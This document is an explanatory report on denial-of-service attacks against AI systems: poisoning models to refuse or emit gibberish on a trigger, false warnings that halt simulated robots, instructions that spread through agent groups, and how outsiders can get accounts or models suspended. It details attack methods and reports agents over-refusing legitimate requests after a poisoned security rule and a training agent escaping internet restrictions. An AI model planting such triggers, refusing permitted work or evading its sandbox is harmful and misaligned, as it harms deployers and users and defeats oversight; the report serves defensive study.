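The resulting models refused new questions and gave plausible reasons. One model, when asked which American state is the largest, replied that it had no access to current information. Training on varied excuses worked better than training on a single stock apology, which taught the models to refuse without giving a reason. The varied excuses were also hard to detect by style in the training data, because they were slightly more predictable to a language model than the genuine answers. The models Shu and colleagues poisoned this way were small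 and are now old. The largest had 6.7 billion parameters, or weights.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their plain attack used 10 examples, each a harmless request followed by a refusal. Their backdoor attack used 20 examples and taught the model to refuse only after a trigger, a bland instruction that could appear in any prompt template.

| Model | Plain attack, 10 examples | Backdoor, 20 examples, trigger present |
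|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% refused | 77.8% refused |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% refused | 12.5% refused |

The backdoor examples seem to have come in pairs, one answering a request normally and the other refusing the same request with the trigger added. If so, both attacks used ten refusals, and the backdoor worked better because the model could connect the refusals to a particular phrase. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the poisoned model universally denies 78% of requests, but an attacker would also need to get the trigger into each request.

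Small amounts of poisoned data can still affect GPT-4o, despite its low figures. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned it on nine normal examples and one very long, repetitive answer, for less than a dollar. When then asked to repeat a word, it continued to its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with about 489 after fine-tuning on ten normal examples. This attack wastes computing power but doesn't cause refusals. It may have been easier to teach because endless repetition is close to what the user asked for, while refusing an ordinary question goes against most of the model's earlier training.

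### Refusing one subject

An attacker can also make a model refuse questions about a single subject. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse questions about men or the Democratic Party, or questions associated with gamers or lawyers. They paired each refusal with a normal answer to the same question about a different group, so the model learned to refuse based on the group.

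Al Mamun and colleagues trained four older open models on data in which 12% of the examples were refusals. The models then refused roughly 88% to 90% of questions on the chosen subjects and about 2% of others. When only 2% of the examples were refusals, Llama 2's refusal rate on the chosen subjects fell from 90.5% to 68%. The training also made 100 passes over the data, compared with three in Shu and colleagues' experiments, and the extra passes may have made the refusals easier to learn.

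The refusals carried over to applications built on the poisoned models. In a medical chatbot, poisoning 1% of the data produced a 23-point gap in how often patients of a targeted ethnicity and other patients got an answer. A program for sorting job applications used a model poisoned to refuse to summarise CVs from one university, and it selected that university's graduates less often than people with otherwise identical CVs.

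This attack doesn't require planted content, because users mention the subject themselves. A developer could find the fault by asking a few questions about the right subject, but few companies would think to check, for example, whether their assistant answers lawyers as readily as accountants.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

When people test a model before release, they use ordinary questions, and sometimes harmful ones, but those questions are unlikely to contain a phrase that only the attacker knows. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe the attacker's training goal as minimising

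L(clean examples) + *λ* · L(triggered examples),

where L measures how far the model's answers are from the ones in the training data, and *λ* sets how much weight the backdoor receives. The first term rewards the model for behaving normally whenever the trigger is absent. The attacker is therefore training the model to pass the tests as well as to refuse.

Suppose a company tests two poisoned models on 5,000 ordinary questions. One refuses 57% of all questions, so the company will probably notice within the first ten. The other refuses every question that contains a certain nine-word sentence. If none of the test questions contains that sentence, the model gets the same score as a clean one, and adding another 5,000 ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal the problem.

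A tester who has the model's weights can examine its internal activity instead. Mahmoud and colleagues built several backdoors into Qwen3-8B, including one that made it refuse simple requests such as translating a sentence. They compared the activity of clean models with that of models poisoned with three other backdoors, and found five internal features that changed in at least two of the three. Suppressing one of these features completely stopped the refusals caused by the refusal backdoor, and strengthening it made the model refuse 39% of requests that had no trigger.

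This is good evidence that the refusal backdoor shares something with other backdoors, and that a tester may be able to find it without guessing the phrase. But Mahmoud and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves and had a clean copy of the model for comparison. A company that downloads a finished model may not have a clean copy, and a customer who uses a model through a provider's interface can't see its internal activity.

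### Poisoned web pages

An attacker who wants to reach the most services would try to poison the web text that developers use in pre-training. This long seemed impractical for large models because researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of a growing dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

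Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

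These models learned to produce gibberish, not refusals. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training, when a model only continues text and hasn't yet learned to answer or decline requests.

The experiment makes refusal backdoors more plausible. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share for three different behaviors, so it probably does for refusals too. A refusal backdoor might need more or fewer than 250 documents.

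The main doubt is whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training, when developers teach the model what to answer and what to refuse. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are easier to implant than a new behavior, since the model can already refuse and has to change less. However, they implanted their refusals during fine-tuning, and no later training followed that might have undone them.

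Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, planted in 0.1% of the pre-training data, still worked after fine-tuning and preference training. The US research programme TrojAI gives 0.001% as the lowest poisoning rate at which simple attacks of this kind have persisted, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that stopped working after preference training on clean data. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

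The most realistic test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pre-training dataset, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that work in a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server. It survived all the later training and was more effective in larger models.

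Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on software changes, that described the harmful command as the correct response to the trigger. These documents usually worked better than sample conversations showing an assistant run the command. They are also harder to filter out of web text than fake chats, because they look like technical documentation.

The study also compared two triggers: a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, and the name of an AI company inside a file path, which could already be on the victim's computer. In the largest model, the file path succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. On prompts without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and their general test scores matched those of clean models.

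A refusal backdoor with an ordinary trigger could be very disruptive. If a model learned to refuse whenever it read the name of a common software package, all the services that used the model to handle that package would be affected, without the attacker having to deliver the trigger.

The 92.7% figure would exaggerate the effect of a refusal backdoor, though. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. That measure suits a break-in, where one success is enough, but a user who gets one refusal in 32 attempts can try again. An agent could score 92.7% while issuing the command in only about 8% of attempts, so a refusal backdoor with the same score might be little more than a nuisance.

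The amount of poison also matters. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

### Votes and preference data

Many chat services ask users to rate answers, and some providers use those ratings in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one malicious user could do with this feedback. The user can't write the model's answers, so they ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. When it picks the false one, they vote for it. After the provider trains on the votes, the model prefers the false statement even when other users ask about the subject.

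A few hundred of these exchanges were enough to implant false facts or insecure programming habits in a seven-billion-parameter model without noticeably lowering its general test scores. Hillel and colleagues didn't try to implant refusals. A user could presumably vote for refusals too, but a provider might get suspicious if one account repeatedly praised a model for declining harmless questions.

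Other experiments suggest that preference training is harder to poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference data rewarded negative opinions about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases on one model and 7% on another, even though both had learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the training pairs. This may be because preference training teaches a model which of two answers is better, but doesn't directly teach it to write the better one. However, the TrojAI report cites research in which 0.5% of poisoned data was enough to cause harmful behavior.

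### How far each route reaches

| Where the poison enters | Who inherits the refusals | What experiments have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | All services on the model, possibly on several developers' models | Gibberish, language switching and a harmful command, but no refusals |
| User feedback | All services on the updated model | False facts and insecure code, but no refusals |
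| Shared fine-tuning data or add-ons | Services whose developers used them | Refusals in open models |
| One deployer's own data | That deployer's services | Refusals in GPT-3.5, and far fewer in GPT-4o |

The strongest evidence that poisoned training data can cause refusals comes from the attacks that reach the fewest services. Zhang and colleagues changed only their own copies of OpenAI's models, so the GPT-3.5 that everyone else used stayed the same. An attacker who poisoned one company's support chatbot this way would stop only that chatbot.

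An attacker could realistically reach some of the services built on a model by poisoning shared files. Developers often download ready-made datasets from public sites such as Hugging Face, as well as adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behavior without retraining all of it. If 400 companies use the same open model and 60 of them install a poisoned adapter, the attacker's phrase works on those 60. Al Mamun and colleagues also poisoned a form of joint training in which several organisations improve one model without sharing their data. A single malicious participant was enough to make the shared model refuse the chosen subject.

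Poisoned web text could affect more models than any other route because competing developers collect many of the same pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training collection. That is more than the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used. But the attacker couldn't know which pages a developer would keep, and might have to wait months for a new model to find out whether the attack had worked.

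A provider that knows the phrase can stop the refusals in its own service, for example by removing the phrase from everything the model receives, as some deployers did with Anthropic's test string. If the provider doesn't know the phrase, retraining on clean data may or may not remove the backdoor. Companies that run downloaded copies would have to apply a fix themselves, and would have no reason to look for one if they had never seen the model refuse.

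## Can a false alarm stop an agent, and can the stop spread?

A false alarm can stop an agent, at least in simulation. In an April 2026 experiment, the most effective short fake warnings made a simulated household robot stop in 38% to 74% of decisions, depending on the model. It is less clear whether such a stop can spread. Researchers have passed disabling instructions from one agent to another, but those instructions kept the agents busy with useless work and didn't set off their safeguards.

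When a model refuses in a chat, the user loses one answer and can usually rephrase the question. When an agent refuses, it may leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each old record once it has copied it, and halts after 400. Neither database is now complete. If a second agent is waiting to send invoices from the new database, it either can't start or bills only some of the customers.

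Agents also have more chances to stop. Zhou and colleagues, who studied the slowing attack on guardrails, report that a typical programming task takes 15 to 30 actions and that the agent they tested assessed the risk of each one.

### False warnings to a robot

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. At each decision, the model received an artificial picture of a room, the conversation so far, a household task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker could only add a few words to the transcript, either an order to stop or a report of danger. In a real house, the words could come from a hidden loudspeaker.

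A household robot should stop when somebody shouts a warning, and in this attack the model correctly applies that policy to a false warning. The classifiers in earlier sections misjudged harmless text, but here a real warning could use exactly the same words, so a more accurate reading of the transcript wouldn't help.

Orders to stop worked better than reports of danger. Averaged over all the test conditions, the orders stopped the robot in 8% to 34% of trials, while reports of smoke, a spill or a nearby child stopped it in 2% to 4%. A report of an overheating motor stopped it in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal say this is because the model can check most dangers against the picture but can't see inside a motor. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is also invisible, yet reporting one stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

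The gas leak caused a lot of disruption in other ways, though. A robot that calls a person over, or keeps acknowledging the warning, isn't doing its task either. Steinberg and Gal therefore measure a disruption success rate (DSR), the share of trials in which the model chooses any disruptive action that doesn't advance the task:

DSR = (stops + alerts to a person + acknowledgements) / all trials.

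When the operator's voice and the false warning were in the same transcript, the gas leak report had a DSR of 59%, but it stopped the robot in only 5% of trials. The DSR should be compared with trials without an attack. Full stops occurred in under 0.5% of those trials, but Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had a DSR of 9.8% to 59.8% in them, depending on its prompt.

The researchers also compared three ways of giving the robot its orders:

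| How the operator gives orders | Share of trials in which the robot stopped |
|---|---|
| By voice, in the same transcript as other sounds | 6.7–12.2% |
| By voice, with each speaker labelled as verified or unknown | 4.9–14.0% |
| As typed text | 2.2–3.9% |

These averages are low because they include weak phrases and seven different prompts, most of which told the model to be wary of audio. Labelling the attacker's voice as unknown clearly helped only one model, InternVL3.5. The paper describes the false warning as part of the audio transcript in one passage and part of the typed message in another, so the reason typed orders were safer is uncertain.

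### Different warnings and repeated ones

Adding a second, different warning helps an attacker more than repeating the first. The table shows the share of decisions in which each model stopped with the six most effective phrases.

| False warnings | Gemini 3 Flash | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 35.8% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
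| Two different ones | 77.5% | 65.8% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

Steinberg and Gal write that two different phrases are two to four times as effective as a repeated one, and elsewhere give the range as two to eight. Their table shows a smaller effect. Two different phrases were more effective on all four models, but the difference was about twofold on Qwen and hardly any on Gemini.

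Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, which is how safety engineers expect a machine to combine its sensors. But a second phrase may simply give the attacker another chance to find one that works. To distinguish between these explanations, they compared pairs of stop orders with pairs that joined a stop order to a danger report. The mixed pairs stopped the robot slightly more often (31.3% against 28.0%), even though danger reports are weaker on their own. With three phrases, the gap was wider (45.3% against 37.6%). These results favour the first explanation, but Steinberg and Gal call it a hypothesis.

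The attack also worked over several turns. In four-turn conversations with an ordinary prompt, between 46% and 99.5% of the turns that contained a false warning ended in some disruption. Qwen's stop rate rose from 28.2% in single decisions to 87.0% in these conversations, and Steinberg and Gal conclude from this that earlier warnings make a model more likely to stop. But the two rates may come from different sets of phrases. With the five strongest phrases and the same prompt, Qwen stopped in 84% of single decisions. GPT-5 Nano stopped in 70% of them, compared with 24% in the conversations.

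Safety training doesn't seem to be the cause, at least in Qwen. The researchers also tested a version of the model whose safety training had been largely undone by editing its weights. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. A general readiness to follow instructions would explain this better than a trained habit of refusing. However, the edited model was erratic. Under most prompts, it chose disruptive actions in 65% to 95% of trials without any attack, so only the figures for full stops allow a fair comparison.

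A loudspeaker reaches only one room, but Steinberg and Gal think an attacker could reach far more robots through a compromised speech-to-text service that a whole fleet relies on. Knowing which model the fleet runs would also help the attacker choose the language of the orders, since models from Chinese developers reacted most strongly to Chinese and those from American developers to English. The experiment didn't include such a service or any physical robot, so it measured only the models' decisions.

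### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

The robot in these tests worked alone. Research on disabling several agents at once goes back to *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks meant to make agents repeat an action endlessly or carry out an irrelevant one. It ran 144 test cases in an emulator that used a language model to simulate the agents' tools. Agents built on GPT-3.5 failed 15.3% of tasks without an attack and 59.4% when the user's request contained an instruction to loop. For GPT-4, the failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1%.

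The researchers then built two working agents, one for e-mail and one for spreadsheets, and used one agent to attack another. The looping attack succeeded in 80% of cases when a spreadsheet agent passed its results to an e-mail agent, and in 30% of cases between two e-mail agents. The attacker controlled the first agent in each case, so the disruption crossed only one link, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have spread to a third agent.

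The effect didn't last either. The agent carried out ten new instructions normally with a successful attack still in its stored history. By contrast, Anthropic's test string could stop Claude again whenever the application sent the history back.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction designed to keep spreading. An agent that follows it repeats the instruction to itself and sends it to every agent it can contact, and they do the same. In theory, the instruction eventually blocks every agent reachable by messages from the first one.

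The researchers tested CORBA in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source systems for building groups of agents. They gave the instruction to one randomly chosen agent, ran each arrangement ten times and measured the share of agents that became blocked. In groups of ten that shared their chat history, CORBA blocked between 30% and 92% of agents, depending on the model and system. The simple looping instruction from *Breaking Agents*, extended with a request to pass it on, blocked between 31% and 64%. But in one group of five GPT-3.5 agents, the older instruction blocked 74%, compared with 22% for CORBA.

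CORBA had a clearer advantage when each agent could contact only some of the others:

| Arrangement | CORBA | Older instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent in the middle | 92–98% | 72–82% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% |

CORBA usually reached its full effect within four to eight turns. In a separate test where six agents talked freely, it had blocked nearly all of them by the twentieth turn. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be less likely to obey such an instruction.

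The damage came from wasteful loops, not from safeguards. *CORBA*'s instruction looks harmless, and a language model monitoring the agents' messages for danger intercepted it less than a quarter of the time. Later work describes the attack similarly. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) attributes it to agents' tendency to follow instructions, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result unproductive message passing. A refusal would have helped, because an agent that declined the instruction wouldn't have forwarded it.

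### Can a refusal spread?

CORBA spreads because a blocked agent keeps sending messages. An agent that halts when it reads a trigger sends nothing more, so its refusal has no obvious way to spread by itself. The incident could still affect other agents that receive the refusal as a reply, read the same trigger or inherit a rule written in response. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a refusal spread from one agent to a second and then to a third, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of the process.

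*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examines what agents do when a search tool refuses to return results. On questions that had no answer in the search material, three models (two versions of Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 24.4% of the time when the tool returned irrelevant passages and 83.7% of the time when it refused. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A refusal can therefore pass from a tool to some agents. But declining was the right response to these questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a refusing tool would stop an agent from answering a question it could answer.

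Refusals in an agent's own history have a weaker effect. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after seeing 20 examples of earlier refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%. For most models, a single example raised the refusal rate by about one percentage point or less. One induced refusal would therefore do little harm this way, but a long shared history full of them might do more.

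The trigger itself can reach several agents through a document they all use. In their guardrail study, Zhou and colleagues planted text in different parts of a multi-agent system and measured how much longer the guardrail's output became. Text in a tool's output had the largest average effect, at 9.7 times the normal length, followed by messages between agents (7.2 times) and shared memory (4.3 times). Agents often rewrote the text before passing it on and removed its security wording, so a trigger that depends on alarming words might stop working after the first agent passes it on.

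Agents that shared a guardrail with the poisoned one also had to wait, which cut the system's output by 23.3%, but they were delayed rather than made to refuse. In a separate test on a coding agent, the planted text caused false ratings of medium and high risk, which Zhou and colleagues say would block legitimate work. That is closer to an induced refusal, but they didn't report how often it happened.

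### Rules that outlive the attack

An attack can also leave behind a rule that makes an agent refuse later requests. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that examines harmful incidents and writes security rules to prevent similar ones. In a simulated workplace chat system, the agent read material containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it obeyed. SED correctly judged this harmful, but the rule it wrote was often too broad and treated adding people as dangerous in general.

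Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one incident, it completed 18 (36%). In a second set of runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in all ten poisoned runs of each set. The attack did not affect unrelated tasks. The agent also resisted all 60 further attempts at the original attack, so an operator who tested only its security would have concluded that SED was working well.

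More incidents didn't broaden the rule. During later harmless use, the completion rate recovered to 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The attack requires an agent that obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resisted it in Noor and Jiang's tests, which left SED with no incident to learn from. But SED sometimes judged legitimate actions harmful and could learn an excessive rule without an attacker.

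*OEP* (2026) describes a related attack on agents that learn from their own experience. The attacker plants experiences that are correct in a special case, and the agent turns them into a general rule that is too cautious. *OEP* argues that agents often examine such rules less strictly than instructions from outside, because they wrote the rules themselves.

Noor and Jiang tested one agent at a time. If 200 agents used the same store of rules, a single incident could make all of them refuse the same kind of request, including agents that would have resisted the attacker's text had they read it. This seems a more plausible way for refusals to spread than a message passed between agents, but it remains untested.

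### A chain of five agents

Suppose five agents work in a chain, each needs the previous agent's result, and each has a 10% chance of halting on a task. The chain completes a task only if no agent halts, so if the halts are independent, it has a 59% chance of completing a task (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

If all five run the same model, read the same trigger and respond alike, either they all halt or none does, so the chain completes 90% of its tasks. The shared model raises the average completion rate because one halt is enough to fail a task, and four more halts on the same task cause no further loss.

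Identical responses become a disadvantage when many chains read the same trigger. Suppose one new trigger a day reaches 1,000 such chains. With independent halts, about 590 chains finish their work each day, and the number hardly varies. With identical responses, all 1,000 finish on an average of nine days out of ten, and none finish on the other day. An attacker who wants one large outage would prefer identical responses, even though the chains complete far more work overall that way.

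In the example, a second model would help as a backup. A spare agent on a different model can take over when the first one halts, which is most useful when every other chain has stopped. Using different models within one chain gives a trigger more chances to stop it, because every agent has to finish.

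## Can an outsider get an account or a whole model shut off?

An outsider's report has already led to the shutdown of a whole model. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for about 18 days because of a US government order, which followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around the model's safeguards. Nothing suggests that the researchers wanted a shutdown. There is no confirmed public case of planted content getting a customer's account suspended, but it is plausible because providers' rules allow them to count flagged requests against the company whose account sent them.

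### From a warning to a suspension

Providers have several options between refusing one request and closing an account. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may delay a reply while it runs more checks, and it doesn't send the reply if a check fails. When it is confident of a violation, it blocks that user from its models. An organisation normally gets a warning e-mail before it loses access.

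In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may limit access before reviewing the activity. It says it is still calibrating these checks and may flag legitimate security work. A customer who thinks the limit is a mistake can ask for access back "before the 7-day period ends", so the restriction apparently lasts a week.

When Anthropic warns a company that calls Claude from its own software, it bases the warning on violations across the company's entire account. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if its members' accounts are in good standing.

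Google's *Abuse monitoring* says Google may respond to abuse with an e-mail to the customer, temporary limits, a temporary suspension or, as a last resort, permanent closure. Google warns companies buying models through its cloud business that severe or repeated abuse can end their access to Google Cloud services. A company that also keeps its website and databases there could therefore lose those along with its AI model. The same rule covers Claude Fable and OpenAI's newest models when Google sells them, and both Google and the model's developer check that traffic for abuse.

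### Safety identifiers

All users of a deployer's service share the deployer's account, so one person's requests can put everyone's access at risk. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers reduce this risk with safety identifiers, which are usually scrambled versions of users' names or e-mail addresses. OpenAI can then connect requests from the same person without learning who that person is.

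OpenAI says that under its cybersecurity rules, human review and warnings come before it cuts off a single identified user. It doesn't say this about organisations that send no user identifiers. A deployer that sends them may therefore get human review as well as a narrower penalty.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* describes a similar option. Deployers can send scrambled user IDs, which help Anthropic locate violations and allow "more targeted action", but the company doesn't promise to leave other users unaffected. Google's abuse rules don't mention an equivalent. Vercel's service passes identifiers to several providers, but Vercel lists no field for Google's own models.

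User identifiers work well against a malicious user, but they could mislead a provider about who is responsible for planted content. Suppose a travel company has 20,000 users, and one of them keeps asking its assistant for help with a weapon. OpenAI can block him without affecting the other 19,999. If he instead plants the request on a hotel's web page, and the assistant reads that page for 300 other users, the flagged requests carry the identifiers of those 300 innocent people.

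OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so it couldn't directly restore access for any of those customers it had blocked. The travel company could issue them new identifiers, but OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, so the travel company would first need to be sure that the block was a mistake.

### Could planted content get an account suspended?

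This would require the provider to treat a planted trigger as the customer's own violation. None of the three companies explains whether, when counting violations, it distinguishes text a user typed from text the model found on a web page.

If a provider counts every message that includes a trigger, one trigger in a stored conversation could produce many violations. TomWikiAssist's repeated failures appeared in its logs as usage policy violations, but neither its own description of the events nor the news reports mention a suspension.

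A warning gives the deployer time to find the cause, if it reads the e-mail and knows where to look. OpenAI now usually allows seven days. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose application had thousands of public users thought it might take more than 14 days to identify and fix the problem. The developer suspected misbehaving users. A line of text on someone else's website would be harder to find.

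OpenAI can also send some deployers a more specific alert when an agent may have accessed or transferred data, or destroyed something, without its owner intending it. The alert identifies the request, which would help a deployer trace the agent's strange behavior to a planted instruction. But OpenAI doesn't describe the reason to customers who have arranged for it not to store their data.

If the service is open to the public, an attacker can sign up, under several names if necessary, and send forbidden requests directly instead of planting content. The safeguard would correctly flag those requests, but it would be a mistake to punish the deployer's other customers for them.

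Stealing a deployer's access key would also work, and the closest documented case may have involved a stolen key. In *Suspended Project with Suspected API Key Abuse*, a Google customer reports losing access to a project after a surge in Gemini use between 21 and 23 March 2026. The customer suspected a stolen key but was still asking Google for the logs that might confirm it. If there was a thief, they probably wanted free computing power, and the suspension was a side effect. The case makes it credible that an outsider can cause a customer to lose access, but it involved heavy use of the account and no known attempt to trigger a safety classifier.

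### Appeals and restoration

| Measure | Who loses access | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks an identifier | One end user | OpenAI can't currently reverse it |
| OpenAI limits access over cybersecurity | One user, or the organisation if it sends no identifiers | Apparently after seven days, or earlier through support |
| Anthropic puts an organisation on hold | The organisation's members | Review on request, with no stated deadline |
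| Google suspends a project | Everyone who depends on the project | Appeal, once the customer has fixed the problem |

Measures that affect more people don't always last longer, since OpenAI's block on one user is harder to reverse than its week-long limit on an organisation. An appeal may take longer than the provider suggests. *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* reports that Google said to expect an answer within two business days but had not replied after two weeks. Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than normal.

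Google asks cloud customers to fix the problem before they appeal, and to explain what caused it and whether somebody broke into the project. A deployer whose agent read a planted trigger may not be able to explain the cause, because nobody broke in and the text may be on a website the deployer doesn't control.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. The figures don't separate businesses from individuals, and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as an unsupported location, so they don't measure how often it wrongly suspends a deployer. Its reviewers do correct many mistakes, but only after the customer has lost access.

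### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern.

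The government's order didn't cover American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept working, so a deployer that had set one up as a fallback could continue.

Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An outsider's act therefore set off the suspension, but the shutdown happened only after the government decided to impose controls and Anthropic decided to apply them to all users.

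The bypass was real, but Anthropic disputes that it was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it names the models it used, so other researchers with access to the report could repeat the comparison.

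On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

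The report also led Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. An attacker who wants a model to refuse more often could benefit from reporting a bypass, even if nobody takes the model offline.

### OpenAI's pause in September

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models, but no outsider prompted it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause came after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

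Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the agent's escape to 2 September, perhaps a misprint for the 20th. Both articles describe training and internal use resuming, so the pause probably didn't interrupt customers' services.

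During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let agents reach the internet, so the alarm had pointed to a real weakness.

### What would an attacker have to fake?

To get a model withdrawn, an attacker would need to convince the provider or a government that it was dangerous. They might not have to invent evidence. Anthropic expects people to find many minor bypasses of its safeguards, and an attacker could exaggerate how serious one is. Getting officials to act would be harder, because an anonymous report would presumably carry less weight than one from Amazon, a major technology company and Anthropic partner.

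After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. An attacker could raise the last score just by publishing the technique. The first score is much harder to fake, because a reviewer can give the same task to weaker models and compare the results.

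Anthropic made that comparison when Fable 5 was already offline, too late to prevent the suspension, but the review helped to end it. The company has since promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, which might let officials check a report before they act on it. It also plans to monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses around the clock.

Forlini (2026) reports that, under OpenAI procedures announced in August, staff must also pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. To force a pause, an attacker would therefore need a false alarm that takes more than 30 minutes to disprove, which is easier to produce than one that survives a full investigation.

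An outsider could try to cause such an alarm by planting instructions on a web page, where an agent in training might read them and do something suspicious. OpenAI has since barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, which closes the most direct route. The rule also applies only to research, so a false alarm would delay OpenAI's work without stopping the services its customers run.

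## How much does the attacker gain when services share one model?

An attacker gains a lot from a shared model if the trigger depends on that model's quirks, but much less if the trigger works on most models. Zhang and colleagues found phrases that blocked 98.8% of harmless requests to Llama Guard 3 but only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. By contrast, the false warnings in Li and colleagues' TabooRAG documents blocked about 70% of answers from the model the attacker had tested them on and about 63% from other models.

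When services share a model, the attacker can search for a trigger only once, test it on an ordinary account, and expect the same response from every service that reads it. How much each advantage helps depends on the attack.

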